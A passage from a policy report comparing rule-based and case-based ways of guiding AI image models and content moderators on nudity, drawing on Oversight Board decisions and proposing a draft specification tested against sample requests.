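*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared cases with rules on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic social media posts were, as judged by two groups with different experience of online abuse. Under the rule-based method, participants worked from written guidelines. Under the case-based method, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the marked cases determined the decision.

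In four of the five groups, the case method matched the group's real decisions significantly more often, by 16 to 23 percentage points. When language models replaced people, the improvement in the same four groups was 21 to 33 points.

Those gains depended on the precedents being binding. In those four groups, participants who looked at the same cases but decided freely did not do significantly better than with the guidelines. The fifth group, a Reddit community that tolerates a lot of ambiguity, showed the opposite pattern. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with models, but their result suggests that a developer should make a model identify the example it is following, because merely showing it a few examples may achieve little.

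The study measured agreement with past decisions, which can be wrong. If Meta had built a library from its own removals of Himba pictures, this method would have consistently removed new ones too.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models either a long list of safety rules or a short general instruction with example cases. All three models complied with disguised harmful requests less often when given the cases than when given the long list. The long list also made every model less helpful with harmless requests. In a second experiment, they trained two of the models on about 500 examples of reasoning, and the versions trained on cases again did better.

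The researchers shortened the rules and added cases at the same time, so either change could have helped. Llama 3 8B also complied with disguised requests more often when given either kind of guidance than when given none. The researchers' final training method only slightly raised the share of harmless requests that models answered, from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent for one model and from 88.8 to 91.2 per cent for the other. The training used only requests that a model should refuse, but a model learning about nudity also needs many examples of requests it should accept.

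*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger system, built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The system describes each post in a fixed format, finds the 16 most similar stored cases and counts each case's label as a vote. A case counts only if the post is similar enough to it, and if none qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The researchers tested the system on posts that stir up hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then revised the policy, which changed the correct label for a fifth of the 50,000 posts. After they updated the stored cases, the system's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent, while the best competing system's fell from 79.5 to 66.0 per cent. A developer that changes its rules on AI-generated nudes could therefore have people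 relabel the affected cases, without retraining anything.

On a separate set of text prompts, the system caught 92.3 per cent of the sexual ones, while the next-best systems caught 87.0 per cent. But that set consists of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites of them, so the result doesn't show whether the system could tell a clinic from a pornographic site.

It may not be able to, because the system stores the reasons for each case only for auditors, and they don't affect the vote. A life-drawing teacher's request may resemble a dozen pornographic requests and only three about teaching, in which case the pornographic ones would outvote the others. Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the number of cases with each label and avoiding near-duplicates, which would help. Letting the model set aside a case whose reason doesn't apply, as participants could in Chen and Zhang's study, would help more.

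A third approach does without a fixed library. *CHAIRO (2026)* presents a moderation model that learns to generate similar cases, draw a rule from them and then decide. This saves a lot of work, but nobody has ruled on the generated cases, so if the model is wrong about what makes a nude artistic, its precedents will contain the same error.

### How the Oversight Board and Meta extend a decision

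The Oversight Board already works partly from cases. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), panels should treat earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. Only full decisions count as precedents, which is sensible because their summaries leave out facts that a later panel might need to compare.

In its 2025 decision on Indigenous women, the Oversight Board distinguished its two earlier nudity decisions on the facts, because published exceptions had covered the earlier posts but not these. It also reused some of their reasoning, such as its wariness of appeals to public morals.

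Meta extends rulings more mechanically. In *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, Bickert (2021) explained how the company, then called Facebook, would apply a ruling to "identical content with parallel context". Policy staff first decide what counts as identical and which contexts are parallel. Operations staff then work out how to find the copies. If the Board orders the company to remove an image, the company may also remove posts that share it approvingly, but should leave up posts that condemn it.

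The company began this process for the Brazilian breast cancer post in February 2021, according to an update to Facebook's notice *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020). In *Oversight Board cases*, Meta describes the same procedure for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and acknowledges that its systems can miss nearly identical pictures.

A ruling does not directly apply to similar pictures, even if they raise the same question. Bickert wrote that the company would consider such content only through the Board's recommendations, which it can reject. The ruling on the visitor's photograph of two Himba women can therefore protect copies of that photograph, but not similar photographs taken by other visitors.

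That limit would make precedents almost useless to the developer of an image model. The model rarely makes the same picture twice, so nearly every request is only similar to an earlier one. For a decision to guide the model, the developer has to store the reasons for it as well as the picture.

### A draft specification

The draft below is an illustration written for this report, and no developer uses it. It combines firm rules, factors, a default and decided examples. The Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta publish "detailed hypotheticals" alongside its rules on health misinformation. OpenAI includes only a few examples in its Model Spec, mostly near difficult boundaries, and uses separate tests for rarer situations.

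Two firm rules apply whatever the purpose:

1. Never produce sexual content involving minors.
2. Never produce an image that shows a real person nude, or sexualises a real person who is clothed, without evidence from outside the conversation that this person agreed to the image. The user's word is not evidence. Treat a full name, a reference photograph or a request for a lookalike as a sign that the person is real.

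For everything else, weigh five factors:

- Purpose: What does the whole request show about how someone will use the picture? Include system instructions, earlier messages and attached text. A single word such as "art" or "medical" counts for little.
- Explicitness: How much has to be visible for that purpose?
- Sexual focus: Do the pose, framing or wording mainly serve arousal? If so, decline, unless the service offers such material to verified adults.
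- Realism: Could a viewer take the picture for a photograph of a real person or event?
- Audience: Who will see the picture, and will they have chosen to?

In unclear cases, the specification would have the model consider what happens if the user's stated purpose is false. If that would harm nobody, the model would make the least explicit and least realistic version that serves that purpose, and tell the user what it changed. If it could harm somebody, the model would ask what the picture needs to show, and decline if the answer doesn't remove the danger.

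The decided examples come in pairs:

| Make it | Don't make it as requested | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A poster of breast cancer symptoms with visible nipples | The same poster with the woman in a seductive pose | The nipples show the symptoms, and the pose adds nothing to them |
| An invented woman holding her bare breasts, for a body-confidence campaign | The same pose, in a request for something arousing | The rest of the request shows what the pose is for |
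| A drawing of Himba women in traditional dress, for an article about the Himba | The same drawing, for an article about the Maya | The second use misrepresents a people's customs |

The pairs are adapted from the disputes over the Brazilian post, Nyome Nicholas-Williams's photographs and the German newspaper's picture. The default is based on the Board's preference for the least intrusive measure that would work.

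The first factor covers the whole request because reviewers make mistakes when they see only part of a post. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* case, Meta wrongly removed part of a poem that a user had spread over several images. Moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs, and missed the context in the others.

### Six requests

The draft is easier to judge beside two simpler texts, also invented. The first is a bare list of rules that bans visible genitals, visible female nipples outside medical material, pornographic images of real people, and sexual content involving minors. The second is a one-sentence appeal to judgement: "Use good judgement about nudity and sex, and respect education, creativity and people's dignity."

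All six requests below concern adults. The answers come from reading the three texts, so they don't show how a trained model would behave.

| Request | Bare rule list | Bare appeal to judgement | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast self-examination diagram | Make it | Make it | Make it |
| Charcoal life study of an invented woman | Refuse | Probably make it | Make it |
| Contraception leaflet showing how to put on a condom | Refuse | Probably make it | Make it, as line drawings |
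| Synthetic documentary photograph of a people who customarily go bare-chested | Refuse | Unclear | Offer a drawing |
| Photorealistic nude of an invented woman, labelled "art" | Refuse | Unclear | Probably offer a painted version |
| Sexualised picture of a named adult in a swimsuit | Make it | Probably refuse | Refuse |

The rule list produces the wrong result for the life study and the leaflet because nobody thought to add exceptions for them. Its author could add both in a minute, and the list would then match the draft on those two requests. Platforms have been fixing their lists this way since the breastfeeding protests.

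The leaflet is easy to judge under the draft, because the rules apply to each picture separately. The drawing of the condom has to show a penis, while a drawing of a couple talking to a nurse needs no nudity. The life study is mostly easy too, because a charcoal drawing of an invented woman can't pass for a photograph and doesn't expose a real person. But many serious life drawings are erotic, and the draft doesn't specify how erotic one can be before arousal becomes its main purpose.

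A harder case is a textbook publisher's request for a realistic documentary photograph of Himba women at a ceremony. The nudity isn't sexual, and a model following the appeal to judgement might reasonably agree for that reason, or refuse because the event never happened. Under the draft, the problem is realism, because a reader would take the picture as a record of a real ceremony. The model should therefore offer a drawing or suggest a real photograph of women who agreed to it.

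Even a drawing can misrepresent the custom. The Oversight Board wanted specialists to decide such cases, but a model answers in seconds, usually without access to a specialist. A developer could pay Himba people to decide some examples in advance, much as Feng and colleagues used lawyers. That would help with Himba customs but not with those of other peoples.

The draft is least clear about the photorealistic nude. The word "art" is weak evidence, but the woman is invented and the user did not ask for a sexual pose. Falsely calling the image art might harm nobody, in which case the model should make a version that looks painted, but that would be useless to a photographer planning the lighting for a shoot. Someone could also pass off a realistic nude as a leaked photograph of a woman who looks similar, which is a reason to ask questions first. Two careful readers could apply the draft and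 reach different answers, so it fails OpenAI's own test of a good rule here. The developer should decide this case next and add it to the examples.

The swimsuit picture shows why the second firm rule covers clothed people. The rule list permits the picture because it isn't pornographic, and xAI's written policy had a similar weakness with Grok's bikini pictures. The appeal to judgement should lead to a refusal, but a user could insist that the woman is a friend who thinks it's funny, and a model that weighs everything might accept the claim. Under the draft's firm rule, the model would have to refuse regardless of that claim.

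The firm rule also has drawbacks. It would block a swimwear designer whose fashion model has agreed, until the developer finds a way to check her consent. It would also block a cartoon of a named prime minister as a naked emperor, which Meta's satire provision might allow. And a name alone doesn't always show whether a request depicts a real person. A novelist might ask for a picture of a heroine who has the same name as a private person about whom the generative model has no information.

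The comparison favours the draft because it is far longer than the other two texts and was written with these disputes in mind. Kaplow's point about crude rules and careful standards applies here too, so the table doesn't prove that a mixture of rules and factors is better than equally careful rules or factors alone.

### Would the earlier decisions have predicted the 2025 one?

A fairer test uses cases that the author of a norm did not choose. The Oversight Board decided the breast cancer case in 2021 and the couple's case in 2023, before it considered the pictures of Indigenous women. Someone who had only the first two decisions might have drawn these clauses from them:

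1. Don't remove a non-sexual picture that informs the public unless the removal protects somebody. (2021)
2. Deal with missing consent directly, instead of relying on a general ban on nudity. (2021)
3. Don't treat a bare chest as sexual because it is a woman's. (2023)
4. If a label or an age limit would be enough, use that instead of removing the picture. (2023)

All four pictures of Indigenous women were non-sexual, and nothing showed that any of the women objected. The clauses therefore give the same answer each time:

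| Post | Prediction | Board majority |
|---|---|---|
| Two Himba women | Restore it | Restore it |
| Himba dance | Restore it | Restore it |
| Yanomami women | Leave it up | Leave it up |
| Karo woman in an article about the Maya | Leave it up | Remove it |

Three of the four predictions were correct, the same score as always guessing that the Board would want the picture up. The first three predictions were also easier than they look, because in 2023 the Board had already partly revealed its view by calling the nudity rule's effect on women who traditionally go bare-chested "severe". The clauses above benefit from hindsight too, since they were written for this test after the 2025 outcome was public.

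The clauses match the Board's results better than its reasons. The Board relied heavily on whether nudity was an accepted custom, but none of the clauses mentions this. The second clause makes consent important but does not say how to recognise it, because the couple in 2023 had posted pictures of themselves. In 2025 other people had posted the pictures, and careful readers disagreed about what they showed. Meta found no sign that the Yanomami women would have agreed to have their picture shared, while the Board noted that they faced the camera and seemed aware of it.

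The clauses fail to predict the majority's decision on the Karo picture because neither earlier case involved a misleading picture. The dissenting members would have left it up, so the clauses predict the minority's view in all four cases. This suggests that the majority added a new consideration, though it doesn't mean the minority was right.

A library of stored cases would have failed here too. In both earlier decisions the Board favoured allowing the posts, so a system that decides by a vote among precedents could only have left the Karo picture up or referred it to a human reviewer. The Board's 2024 decision on AI-generated nudes of two public figures would have added two examples of removal, but those pictures sexualised women without their consent and look little like a photograph of a mother holding her child.

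The draft includes a version of the Karo case to fill that gap. The developer can then test the enlarged library on the Board's next nudity decision. People who haven't seen the outcome should first write down their predictions and reasons, and the developer should check both against the decision.
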